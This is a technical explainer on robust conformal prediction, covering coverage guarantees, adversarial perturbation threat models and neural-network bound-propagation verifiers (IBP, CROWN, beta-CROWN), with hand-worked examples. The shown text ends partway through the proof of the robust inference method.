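# Robust conformal prediction from neural network verification and bound propagation

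## Prediction sets and the coverage an attacker can break

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a predictive model's output into a set of possible answers, guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 90%. The set is a list of labels for a classifier and an interval for a model that predicts a number. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works or how good it is, and only a mild one about the data. This makes the method attractive for neural networks, whose own probability estimates are often unreliable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the mathematical framework to a 2005 book by Vladimir Vovk and coauthors, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*, and the version in common use, split conformal prediction, to a 2002 paper by Harris Papadopoulos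 and colleagues.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee relies on the mild assumption that new inputs come from the same source as the data used to calibrate the method. An attacker who alters an input, even by an amount too small for a person to notice, violates this assumption. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) reports that such alterations cut the share of prediction sets containing the true label from 90% to about 30% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Robust conformal prediction methods build on the ordinary procedure to restore the guarantee. Some use a verifier, an algorithm that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, while others average the model's behaviour over random noise.

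### Scores, threshold and set

Suppose a trained classifier f gives every label y a probability f(x)_y for the input x. Nothing forces these probabilities to be accurate. Split conformal prediction uses them only as raw material for a nonconformity score S(x, y), a number that is high when label y fits input x badly. The simplest common choice is one minus the predicted probability:

S(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y

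Some authors use a conformity score instead, where a higher value means a better fit. Negating it gives a nonconformity score and does not change the guarantee.

The user also needs a calibration set, which consists of n labelled examples that the model never saw in training, and an error rate α. The target coverage, meaning the probability that the set contains the true label, is then 1 − α. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the procedure in a form that comes down to four steps:

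1. Compute the score of the true label for each calibration example.
2. Sort these n scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input x, compute the score of every possible label.
4. Return the prediction set C(x) = {y : S(x, y) ≤ q}.

Suppose nine calibration examples have the invented scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.70, and α = 0.2. Since (9+1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, q = 0.45, so a label enters the set when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.55. For a new photograph of a cat, the model gives 0.62 to "cat", 0.33 to "dog" and 0.05 to "horse". Their scores are 0.38, 0.67 and 0.95, so the prediction set is {cat}.

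A stricter coverage target makes the set larger. At α = 0.1 the formula picks the ninth smallest score, q = 0.70, and the set becomes {cat, dog}. At α = 0.05 it would pick the tenth smallest of nine scores, which does not exist, so the convention is to set q to infinity, which puts every label in the set. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts α to at least 1/(n+1). A set can also be empty. With q = 0.45, a photograph to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 gets no labels, so the set misses the true one.

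### Why the true label usually gets in

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. A sequence of random examples is exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering, meaning the examples were equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeability is a weaker requirement because draws without replacement from a finite pool are also exchangeable and are not independent.

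If the nine calibration examples and the test example are exchangeable, so are their ten scores. In the illustration, the scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.45 and 0.70, where 0.38 is the cat's score. If we know these values but not which one belongs to the test example, each has a one in ten chance of being the test score. If the test score is one of the eight smallest, the eighth smallest of the other nine is 0.45, so the prediction set includes the true label. If the test score is 0.45 or 0.70, the eighth smallest of the other nine is 0.38, so the set excludes the true label. The set therefore includes the true label with probability 8/10, which is exactly the 80% target.

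The general proof is the same count. Without ties, the test score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score with probability k/(n+1), because it is equally likely to take any of the n+1 places in the joint ranking. Putting k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ gives

P[Y ∈ C(X)] ≥ 1 − α

where X and Y stand for the random test input and its true label. Ties between scores can only push this probability up. If there are none, Angelopoulos and Bates add an upper limit of 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so with a large calibration set the coverage is close to the target from both sides.

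Because the network is trained on separate data, S is a fixed function that treats calibration and test examples alike. If the network had also trained on the calibration examples, it would probably fit them better than new ones, so their scores, and therefore q, would be too low.

The quality of the model affects the size of the sets but not whether the coverage guarantee holds. Even if the scores were random noise, coverage would be valid. The sets would be random samples of the labels, large enough to contain the right one as often as the user demanded.

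### What the probability averages over

Coverage of 80% is a probability over the random draw of both the calibration set and the test example, so the chance of a correct set for a particular input can be higher or lower. In an extreme example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the sets always contain the truth for group A, which makes up 90% of a population, and never for group B, which makes up the other 10%. Overall coverage is still 90%, as promised. Conditional coverage, which would hold for every input separately, is impossible to guarantee in general without further assumptions. The score 1 − f(x)_y gives small sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often.

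The coverage guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, but a user calibrates once and uses one threshold, whose true coverage may be above or below the target. When scores have no ties, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−l and l, where l is (n+1)α rounded down. For nine calibration examples and α = 0.2, the distribution is Beta(8, 2), with mean 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a given set could easily give 70% or 90% coverage. With 1,000 examples and a target of 90%, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

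Robust methods inherit both kinds of averaging. They protect average coverage against an attacker but do not guarantee coverage for each input.

### What the attacker may do

The attacker takes a clean test input x with true label y and replaces it with a nearby x̃, hoping to push y out of the prediction set. "Nearby" needs a norm, which measures the size of the change δ = x̃ − x. Three are in use:

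- the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates;
- the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary distance;
- the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single coordinate.

The perturbation ball of radius ε around x contains every input within that distance:

B_ε(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε}, with p = 1, 2 or ∞

A radius ε means little without its norm, because the same change can have a different size in each norm. For an input with two coordinates, the change δ = (0.03, −0.04) has size 0.07 in ℓ1, 0.05 in ℓ2 and 0.04 in ℓ∞, so ε = 0.05 allows it under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1. The sizes differ far more for images. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers, and moving each of them by 0.02 gives a change of size 0.02 in ℓ∞, about 1.1 in ℓ2 and about 61 in ℓ1.

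These balls are symmetric, meaning that if x̃ lies within ε of x, then x lies within ε of x̃. The defender relies on this symmetry because it sees only x̃ and has to reason about a clean input nearby. Some other kinds of perturbation are not symmetric. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) discusses binary data in which the attacker may switch on a few bits and switch off a different number. Going from the perturbed input back to the clean one then requires swapping the two limits.

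The threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and can do, also assumes that the calibration data are clean. The attacker knows the model, including its weights, but changes only the test input, and the change is too small to alter the true label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, call this evasion. They distinguish it from poisoning, a separate attack that needs different defences, in which the attacker corrupts the features or labels of calibration examples to shift the threshold.

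The threat model allows every point of the ball, not only those that known attack programs find, because researchers have repeatedly proposed defences that stopped existing attacks and then failed against better ones. A guarantee over the whole ball does not depend on how the attacker searches.

### How an attack defeats the threshold

The attacker slightly alters the cat photograph, and the model now gives 0.38 to "cat", 0.57 to "dog" and 0.05 to "horse". The score of the true label rises from 0.38 to 0.62, above q = 0.45, while the score of "dog" drops to 0.43, so the prediction set is {dog}.

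The ranking argument fails because the nine calibration scores come from clean inputs, while the test score comes from an input that an attacker chose to make the score large. Swapping the test score with a calibration score changes the joint distribution, so the ten scores are no longer exchangeable and the test score is no longer equally likely to take any rank.

In the earlier example with ten values, assume for simplicity that the attacker can raise the true label's score by 0.24 on any input. The prediction set then contains the true label only if its clean score plus 0.24 is at most the threshold. Only the clean scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 meet this condition, so coverage falls from eight cases in ten to four.

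The clean test score, which the defender never sees, is still exchangeable with the calibration scores. Every repair relies on this fact. A defender who can bound how far an attack moves the score can allow for that movement, either at test time or in the threshold. Gendler and colleagues were the first to propose such a repair, and they raised the threshold by the bound.

### Robust coverage, in two strengths

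A robust method returns an enlarged set C_ε(x̃) for the possibly attacked input. The goal is coverage of at least 1 − α despite the attack, and authors write this down in ways that are not equivalent. Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, which introduced the verifier-based approach, use a form that puts the attack outside the probability:

for every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε: P[Y ∈ C_ε(X + δ)] ≥ 1 − α

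Read literally, someone fixes the perturbation δ first, the data arrive afterwards, and coverage holds for that δ. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski put the whole ball inside the probability:

P[Y ∈ C_ε(x̃) for every x̃ ∈ B_ε(X)] ≥ 1 − α

Here, with probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the data, no point in the ball would remove the true label from the prediction set. This guarantee implies the weaker one.

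A small example shows how the weak and strong forms differ. Suppose there are ten equally likely test inputs, a fixed rule for making sets, and an attacker with only two perturbations. One perturbation removes the true label from the set on inputs 1 and 2, and the other does so on inputs 3 and 4. Applying either perturbation to every input leaves coverage at 80%, but an attacker who looks at each input before choosing succeeds on all four, which lowers coverage to 60%. At α = 0.2, the weak form therefore holds and the strong form fails. The strong form fits the threat because an attacker who knows the model will normally look at the input first.

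Some definitions fall between the two as written but can be read as equivalent to the strong form. Massena and colleagues require coverage for any random point that always lies in the ball around the test input. If that point may depend on the true label and the calibration data as well as on the input, the attacker can pick an uncovered point whenever one exists, so the requirement is as demanding as the strong form.

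*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) points out that methods that add random noise at prediction time need another wording, because whether the set contains the label then depends on the noise as well as the input. Its method guarantees coverage of attacked inputs on average over the noise, whereas earlier methods guarantee that a label covered on the clean input stays covered on the attacked one. The average guarantee can fail if the noise is fixed and the attacker can adapt to it.

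### Three measures

A method that always returned every label would satisfy the strong form of robust coverage for any ε, but its prediction sets would give the user no information. Comparisons between methods therefore use three measures.

A method is sound if its stated coverage holds under the stated threat model for the procedure as run on a computer. Establishing soundness takes a proof, because the attack used in an experiment may not be the worst in the ball. Experiments can only show that a method is unsound. Set size is the average number of labels in a prediction set, or the average length of an interval, and smaller is more informative. The papers often call it efficiency, which can be confused with speed. Compute is the time and memory a method needs, both once for calibration and again for each new input.

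## How a verifier bounds a network's outputs over a ball

To bound how far an attack can move the score 1 − f(x)_y, a defender needs the lowest and highest probability the network gives label y anywhere in the perturbation ball. A verifier passes a description of the whole ball through the layers and returns lower and upper bounds on each output that hold for every input in the ball.

### What sound and complete mean

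Write f for a single output of the network. A verifier returns a lower bound f⊥ and an upper bound f⊤ with

f⊥ ≤ min f(x′) and f⊤ ≥ max f(x′), over all x′ in B_ε(x)

A verifier whose bounds always satisfy these inequalities is sound. Jeary and colleagues call it complete if it can compute the minimum and maximum exactly, and incomplete if its bounds are valid but may be loose. If the network has several outputs, the bounds hold for each one separately, and each extreme may come from a different input.

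Most verification papers start from the yes/no question of whether f(x′) is positive for every x′ in the ball. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call a verifier sound if its "yes" is always correct, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. If an incomplete verifier computes a lower bound of f⊥ = −0.1, the question stays open, since the true minimum might still be positive. Completeness corresponds to finding the exact minimum, because a user could run a complete verifier on f − c for different constants c and close in on the minimum by bisection. Conformal prediction uses the numerical bounds themselves, and a loose bound makes the prediction sets larger without breaking their coverage.

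Attack programs instead give an upper bound on the minimum. The minimum is no higher than the lowest value they find, but an untried input could give a lower one. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a network still classified correctly after a standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a "two".

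Computing exact bounds is NP-hard, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that, despite considerable progress, hard cases often can't be solved with a reasonable amount of computation. Most practical verifiers therefore start with loose bounds that are quick to compute, then use more computation to tighten them.

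### A network small enough to solve by hand

One small network can show what each method gains and loses. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂

f = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1

The most common activation function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its input z is called the neuron's pre-activation. Suppose the network's input is (0.5, 0), where the output is 1, and an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.5, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5. Then x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5.

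Both pre-activations can be positive or negative inside this ball. Such neurons are called unstable, and they are the only source of difficulty. Once we fix the signs of z₁ and z₂, the network is a linear function, whose extremes are easy to find:

| z₁ | z₂ | Output | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | 1 + 2x₂ | 0 to 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | 1 + x₁ + x₂ | 1 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | 1 − x₁ + x₂ | 0 to 1 |
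| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 1 | only at the point (0, 0) |

The exact range is therefore [0, 2]. This calculation is complete verification done by hand. The method scales badly because k unstable neurons give up to 2^k sign patterns, so 30 of them could give more than a billion cases.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) avoids the cases by keeping only a lower and an upper number for each neuron. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b, changes them as follows:

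μ_new = Wμ + b

r_new = |W| r

Here |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. We use absolute values because, in the worst case, each input coordinate shifts in whichever direction moves the result furthest, so the contributions add up whatever the signs of the weights. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, maps the two ends of the interval to the two ends of the new one. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

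In the small network, the input has centre (0.5, 0) and radius (0.5, 0.5). Each hidden neuron has weights of size 1, so both pre-activations have centre 0.5 and radius 1, giving the interval [−0.5, 1.5]. ReLU turns this into [0, 1.5], with centre 0.75 and radius 0.75. The output has centre 0.75 − 0.75 + 1 = 1 and radius 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5, so IBP returns [−0.5, 2.5].

Every interval before the last step was exact, and the bound becomes loose when that step combines them. An output of 2.5 would require ReLU(z₁) = 1.5 and ReLU(z₂) = 0 at the same input, but z₁ reaches 1.5 only at (1, 0.5), where z₂ is 0.5. IBP does not track that both neurons depend on the same inputs, so it bounds the output as if each could reach its extreme independently.

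IBP's interval is too wide even without the ReLUs. If we delete them, the network becomes 1 + 2x₂, whose range is still [0, 2], but IBP would return [−1, 3]. These errors accumulate over many layers, and the final interval is often too wide to be useful for networks trained in the ordinary way, though developers can train networks so that it stays narrow.

### CROWN

Linear bound propagation accounts for the inputs that neurons share. It bounds the output by linear functions of x instead of constants, so terms from different neurons can cancel. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

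Affine layers are already linear, so only the activations need approximating. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation z lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, ReLU(z) equals z, and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0, so stable neurons cause no error. For an unstable neuron, CROWN encloses the bent ReLU curve between two straight lines:

a z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the curve's two endpoints and is the lowest straight line that stays above the curve. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. Later papers write this slope as α, which is unrelated to the error rate α of conformal prediction.

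In the small network, both neurons have l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, so the upper line is 0.75z + 0.375. To bound the output from above, we use the upper line wherever a neuron enters with a positive weight and the lower line wherever it enters with a negative one:

f ≤ 0.75z₁ + 0.375 − a z₂ + 1

Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ gives

f ≤ (0.75 − a)x₁ + (0.75 + a)x₂ + 1.375

A deeper network needs the same step repeatedly. CROWN starts with the output as a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations, replaces each activation with one of its two lines, and rewrites the result in terms of the layer before. It repeats this until only x is left. This backward substitution needs l and u for every unstable neuron, and CROWN finds them with the same procedure, working from the first layer onwards and treating each neuron as if it were the output. Zhang and colleagues also extend the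 method to curved activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, which they enclose between chords and tangents.

The last step is to find the maximum of a linear function w·x + c over the ball. For a ball of radius ε around x₀ in the ℓp norm, the maximum is

w·x₀ + c + ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

and the minimum of a linear lower bound has a minus sign in front of ε. The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. An ℓ∞ ball calls for the ℓ1 norm of the weights, an ℓ1 ball for their ℓ∞ norm, and an ℓ2 ball for their ℓ2 norm. This formula makes CROWN usable with every norm in the usual threat models.

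Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a = 1 when u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise. Here u = 1.5 exceeds |l| = 0.5, so a = 1, and the bound becomes −0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 1.375. At the centre (0.5, 0) this equals 1.25. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 2, so the attacker can add at most 0.5 × 2 = 1, which gives an upper bound of 2.25. Flipping the sign of x₂ turns f into 2 − f and leaves the ball unchanged, so the lower bound is 2 − 2.25 = −0.25. CROWN's range is therefore [−0.25, 2.25], and each end is half as far from the true extreme as the same end of IBP's range.

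The remaining looseness comes from the gap between the lines and the ReLU curve. The linear bound reaches 2.25 at the input (0, 0.5), where the network outputs 1.5. At that input, z₁ = 0.5, and the upper line gives 0.75 where the ReLU gives 0.5. For the other neuron, z₂ = −0.5, and the lower line gives −0.5 where the ReLU gives 0. These errors of 0.25 and 0.5 add up to the 0.75 difference between the bound and the output.

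### Choosing the slopes: α-CROWN

Zhang and colleagues' rule for a minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU curve, one neuron at a time. In the small network that area is 0.125 for a = 1 and 0.375 for a = 0.75. But a small area at one neuron does not guarantee a tight bound at the output. Maximising the linear function above for a general slope gives

upper bound = 2.5 − a/2 if a ≤ 0.75

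upper bound = 1.75 + a/2 if a ≥ 0.75

With a = 0 this bound is 2.5, no better than IBP. The best choice is a = 0.75, which removes x₁ from the bound and gives 2.125. By symmetry, the optimised range is [−0.125, 2.125].

An older method called Fast-Lin always uses a slope of u/(u − l), which is 0.75 here, so it gives a tighter bound on this network than CROWN's default. On larger networks, the default is usually tighter. Zhang and colleagues report that it certified attack radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's on two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer.

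Neither rule is best everywhere, so Xu and colleagues optimise the slopes, a method now known as α-CROWN. They use the gradient of the final bound with respect to all the slopes to adjust them step by step, keeping each between 0 and 1. Every slope in that range gives a valid line, so the bound is sound even if the optimiser doesn't find the best slopes.

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) prove in *Fastened CROWN* that if each activation has one fixed line above it and one below, and the method uses the same lines throughout, CROWN's formula gives the best bound those lines allow. A linear programming solver, which optimises linear functions under linear constraints, could not improve on it. Tightening the bound therefore requires better lines, which is why the slopes are worth tuning. Lyu and colleagues also show that each neuron in a later layer can use its own set of lines.

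A linear program can give a tighter bound by using both extreme lower lines, z and 0, at once. Together with the chord, they form a triangle around the ReLU curve. When the neurons' intervals [l, u] are held fixed, α-CROWN with ideal slopes gives exactly the same bound as this linear program, and in the small network both give 2.125. In deeper networks, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than the linear program because better slopes in early layers also narrow the intervals of later neurons, which the linear program treats as fixed.

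α-CROWN matters for robust conformal prediction because Jeary and colleagues used it for their two smaller image classifiers, and plain CROWN for the largest. Their paper describes α-CROWN as a branch-and-bound algorithm that tightens CROWN's bounds. That does not match Xu and colleagues' paper, where optimising the slopes is a way to compute one bound, and branch and bound is a separate outer procedure that calls it many times. Jeary and colleagues also list α-CROWN among incomplete verifiers, which fits slope optimisation without branching. Their coverage guarantee is unaffected, since it requires only sound bounds, but readers should not take the reported set sizes as the best that branch and bound could achieve.

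They ran both methods with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library named after linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the family of methods that includes CROWN. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) generalised CROWN to arbitrary computational graphs, so users do not have to derive the substitutions by hand for each new architecture. The library handles networks as complicated as DenseNet, an image classifier with many connections between layers, and the Transformer.

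The norm of the ball also affects how loose the linear bounds are. The next table repeats the calculation for balls of radius 0.5 around the same input in three different norms. The exact range is [0, 2] in every case, because all three balls contain the points (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), where the network reaches its extremes.

| Ball | Range of z₁ and z₂ | CROWN with the best slope |
|---|---|---|
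| ℓ1 | [0, 1] | [0, 2] |
| ℓ2 | [−0.21, 1.21] | [−0.03, 2.03] |
| ℓ∞ | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−0.125, 2.125] |

In the ℓ1 ball neither neuron can become negative, so the network is linear there and CROWN makes no error at all.

### Branch and bound, and β-CROWN

No choice of slopes brings the upper bound for the ℓ∞ ball below 2.125. A tighter bound requires considering the sign patterns again, but only as many as necessary. Branch and bound picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two branches, one where the neuron's pre-activation is at least zero and one where it is negative. The neuron is linear in each branch, so it needs no approximating lines. An incomplete verifier bounds the output in both branches, and the lower of the two lower bounds holds for the whole ball. If that bound is not tight enough, the procedure splits again.

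A single split on the sign of z₂ raises the small network's lower bound from −0.125 to 0, which is the exact minimum. Where z₂ ≥ 0, its ReLU equals z₂, so f ≥ z₁ − z₂ + 1 = 1 + 2x₂, which is never below 0. Where z₂ < 0, its ReLU is 0, so f ≥ 1.

Splitting on z₁ works less well, and it exposes a weakness of bound propagation. In the branch where z₁ < 0, the output is 1 − ReLU(z₂), and the upper line for the second neuron gives

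f ≥ 0.625 − 0.75z₂

Minimising this over the whole ball gives −0.5, a worse bound than before the split. The minimum is at the input (1, −0.5), which is outside the branch because z₁ = 0.5 there. CROWN uses the condition z₁ < 0 to simplify one neuron but does not restrict the minimisation to inputs that satisfy it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, restore the condition with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Because z₁ is negative throughout the branch, adding βz₁ can only lower the right-hand side there, so the bound stays valid:

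f ≥ 0.625 − 0.75z₂ + βz₁

With β = 0.75, the terms in x₁ cancel, leaving 0.625 + 1.5x₂, which is at least −0.125. The multiplier penalises inputs outside the branch, which recovers the tightness lost in the split. In a branch where the neuron is positive, the added term is −βz₁ instead. As with the slopes, every permitted value of the multiplier gives a sound bound, and gradient steps can tune the slopes and multipliers together.

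The same idea tightens the intervals of other neurons. When z₁ < 0, z₂ cannot exceed 1, though its upper bound over the full ball is 1.5. Redrawing the upper line of z₂ for the shorter interval raises this branch's bound to 0. The other branch, where z₁ ≥ 0, stays at −0.125, so the overall bound does not improve until the verifier also splits on z₂. The order of the splits therefore matters a great deal, and verifiers use heuristics to estimate which split will improve the bound most.

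Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete. With plain CROWN, the procedure is incomplete even after it has split every unstable neuron. Some combinations of neuron signs are contradictory, so their branches contain no inputs. CROWN cannot detect that these branches are empty, and a poor bound for one of them can prevent the procedure from ever reaching an answer. Xu and colleagues dealt with this by calling a linear programming solver when their method stopped making progress. With β-CROWN, the multipliers can raise the lower bound of a contradictory branch without limit, which shows that the branch is empty.

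A user can also stop the search early and keep the lowest bound among the unfinished branches, which is sound but incomplete. How much the extra work helps depends on the network. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, trained on MNIST handwritten digits, CROWN proved 16.0% of 1,000 test images robust. β-CROWN with branch and bound, helped by exact intervals for some neurons, proved 69.9%, and attacks showed that no verifier could exceed 84.2%. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet, the corresponding figures were 24.1%, 24.8% and 24.8%, so no verifier could improve on CROWN by more than 0.7 percentage points.

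Branch and bound written for yes/no questions discards a branch as soon as its lower bound is positive, since that settles the question for that branch. A defender who wants the minimum itself for conformal prediction has to keep splitting until the lower and upper bounds on it are close enough.

### Exact solvers

Before branch and bound on graphics processors became common, complete verifiers mostly relied on general-purpose solvers. One group uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which decides whether any solution satisfies a mixture of logical conditions and arithmetic constraints. Each ReLU with input z becomes the condition that either z ≥ 0 and the output is z, or z ≤ 0 and the output is 0. The solver then searches for an input in the ball that violates the desired property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds. Reluplex, an SMT verifier from 2017, could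 take several hours on a single example for a network with 300 neurons, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The other main approach is mixed-integer programming, which extends linear programming with variables that must be whole numbers. For an unstable neuron with output h, a standard encoding adds a switch t that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u t, h ≤ z − l(1 − t)

If t = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if t = 0, they force h = 0. The solver then minimises and maximises the network's output over the inputs and all the switches, which gives the exact range. The linear relaxation differs only in letting t take any value between 0 and 1, which reduces the constraints on h and z to the triangle described above, with CROWN's upper line as its top edge.

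These solvers also search through cases. Xu and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Rudy Bunel and coauthors with showing that many complete verifiers are forms of branch and bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes the leading current tools as combinations of the two kinds that use convex relaxations to speed up a complete search.

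In practice, a time limit makes any complete verifier incomplete. Gowal and colleagues ran a mixed-integer solver for up to ten minutes on each test image and tried a linear program if the solver failed. If both failed, they counted the image as vulnerable, so their error rates may be too high but not too low. A conformal method can handle a timeout similarly by using the best sound bound available at that point.

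### From logits to probabilities

Classifiers usually end with a softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities. These raw outputs are called logits. Writing g_j for the logit of label j, the probability of label y is

p_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(g_j − g_y)), with the sum over all labels j other than y

This expression rises with g_y and falls with every other logit. If a verifier has bounded each logit by l_j ≤ g_j ≤ u_j, the possible logits lie in a box, and the probability takes its extreme values at two corners. It is highest when g_y = u_y and all other logits are at their lower bounds, and lowest when g_y = l_y and the others are at their upper bounds. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, state the rule in terms of differences. If each g_j − g_y lies between d_j and D_j, then

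1 / (1 + Σ exp(D_j)) ≤ p_y ≤ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(d_j))

The box always gives valid bounds on the differences, d_j = l_j − u_y and D_j = u_j − l_y, but a verifier that bounds the differences directly may give tighter ones.

The small network shows how large the improvement can be. Suppose a classifier has only the labels "cat" and "dog", with logits ReLU(z₁) + 1 and ReLU(z₂). The difference between them is then f, and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + exp(−f)), which is 0.731 at the centre of the ball. Over the ball, the cat logit ranges over [1, 2.5] and the dog logit over [0, 1.5]. These intervals are exact, so even a complete verifier would return them if asked about each logit separately. The corners of the box nevertheless give a difference between −0.5 and 2.5, the same as IBP, and a probability between 0.378 and 0.924. Bounding the difference as a single output gives the following:

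| Method applied to the difference | Range of the difference | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.378 to 0.924 |
| CROWN, slope 1 | [−0.25, 2.25] | 0.438 to 0.905 |
| CROWN, best slope 0.75 | [−0.125, 2.125] | 0.469 to 0.893 |
| Complete verifier | [0, 2] | 0.500 to 0.881 |

A difference of two logits is a linear function of the last hidden layer, so the verifier subtracts one row of the final weight matrix from another and treats the result as the output. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for CROWN, and Gowal and colleagues do it for IBP. Merging the rows tightens IBP's bounds when the two logits share a hidden neuron, so it doesn't help in the cat-and-dog example, where they share none. If one hidden neuron h lies between 0 and 1 and the logits are 2h and h, separate intervals allow a difference from −1 to 2, while the merged layer gives h, which ranges from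 0 to 1.

With more than two labels, the formula remains sound but is generally no longer exact, even if a complete verifier has bounded every difference. One input may bring "dog" closest to "cat" while another does the same for "horse", but the formula combines the two bounds as if both happened at the same input. The number of differences also grows quickly, from 45 for ten labels to 19,900 for 200.

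The corner formula yields a constant, which discards the relation between the probability and the logits. Wei and colleagues' main contribution is a set of bounds that remain functions of the logits. The lower bounds are convex and the upper bounds are concave, so an optimiser can combine them with constraints from the rest of the network. One of the upper bounds relies on the logarithm of a softmax probability being a concave function of the logits. They prove that this bound is always at least as tight as the linear upper bounds in earlier work on verifying Transformers. Such bounds are especially useful when the softmax is in the middle of a network, as in a Transformer's attention layers, because the bounds for later layers are computed from them.

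## From output bounds to robust classification sets

Bounds on a probability turn directly into bounds on the nonconformity score S(x, y) = 1 − f(x)_y. Suppose a verifier has found that the probability of label y lies between f⊥(x)_y and f⊤(x)_y everywhere in the perturbation ball around x. The score of y over the same ball then lies between a best-case score and a worst-case score:

s⊥(x, y) = 1 − f⊤(x)_y

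s⊤(x, y) = 1 − f⊥(x)_y

"Best" and "worst" refer to how well the label fits, so the best-case score is the lower of the two.

Jeary and colleagues use these numbers in two separate methods, both called verifiably robust conformal prediction (VRCP). Robust inference (VRCP-I) calibrates as usual and gives each label its best-case score at test time. Robust calibration (VRCP-C) computes worst-case scores on the calibration set, which raises the threshold, and then scores test inputs as usual. Zargarbashi and colleagues published the same two constructions in the same year for any valid bounds on the score, but derived their own bounds from random noise instead of a verifier.

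### Robust inference

The threshold q comes from clean calibration scores, as before. When an input x̃ arrives, the defender runs the verifier on the ball around x̃ and returns

C_ε(x̃) = {y : s⊥(x̃, y) ≤ q}

A label stays out of this set only if the verifier has proved that its score exceeds q at every input within ε of x̃. In the earlier example, an attack on a cat photograph raised the score of "cat" from 0.38 to 0.62, above q = 0.45. The defender can't tell which nearby photograph is the original, but the original is within ε of x̃ and its score for "cat" is 0.38. Any sound best-case score for "cat" is therefore at most 0.38, which is below q, so the label returns to the set.

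The first theorem of Jeary and colleagues generalises this. Let x be a clean input with true label y, and let x̃ be any point in B_ε(x).

1. The ball is symmetric, so x lies in B_ε(x̃).
2. The verifier is sound, so s⊥(x̃, y) is at most the minimum of S(x′, y) over all x′ in B_ε(x̃).
3. By line 1, x is one of those points, so this minimum is at most S(x, y).
4. Hence s⊥(x̃, y) ≤ S(x, y). If S(x, y) ≤ q, then y belongs to C_ε(x̃).
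5. The clean test score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, so S(X, Y) ≤ q with probability at least 1 − α.

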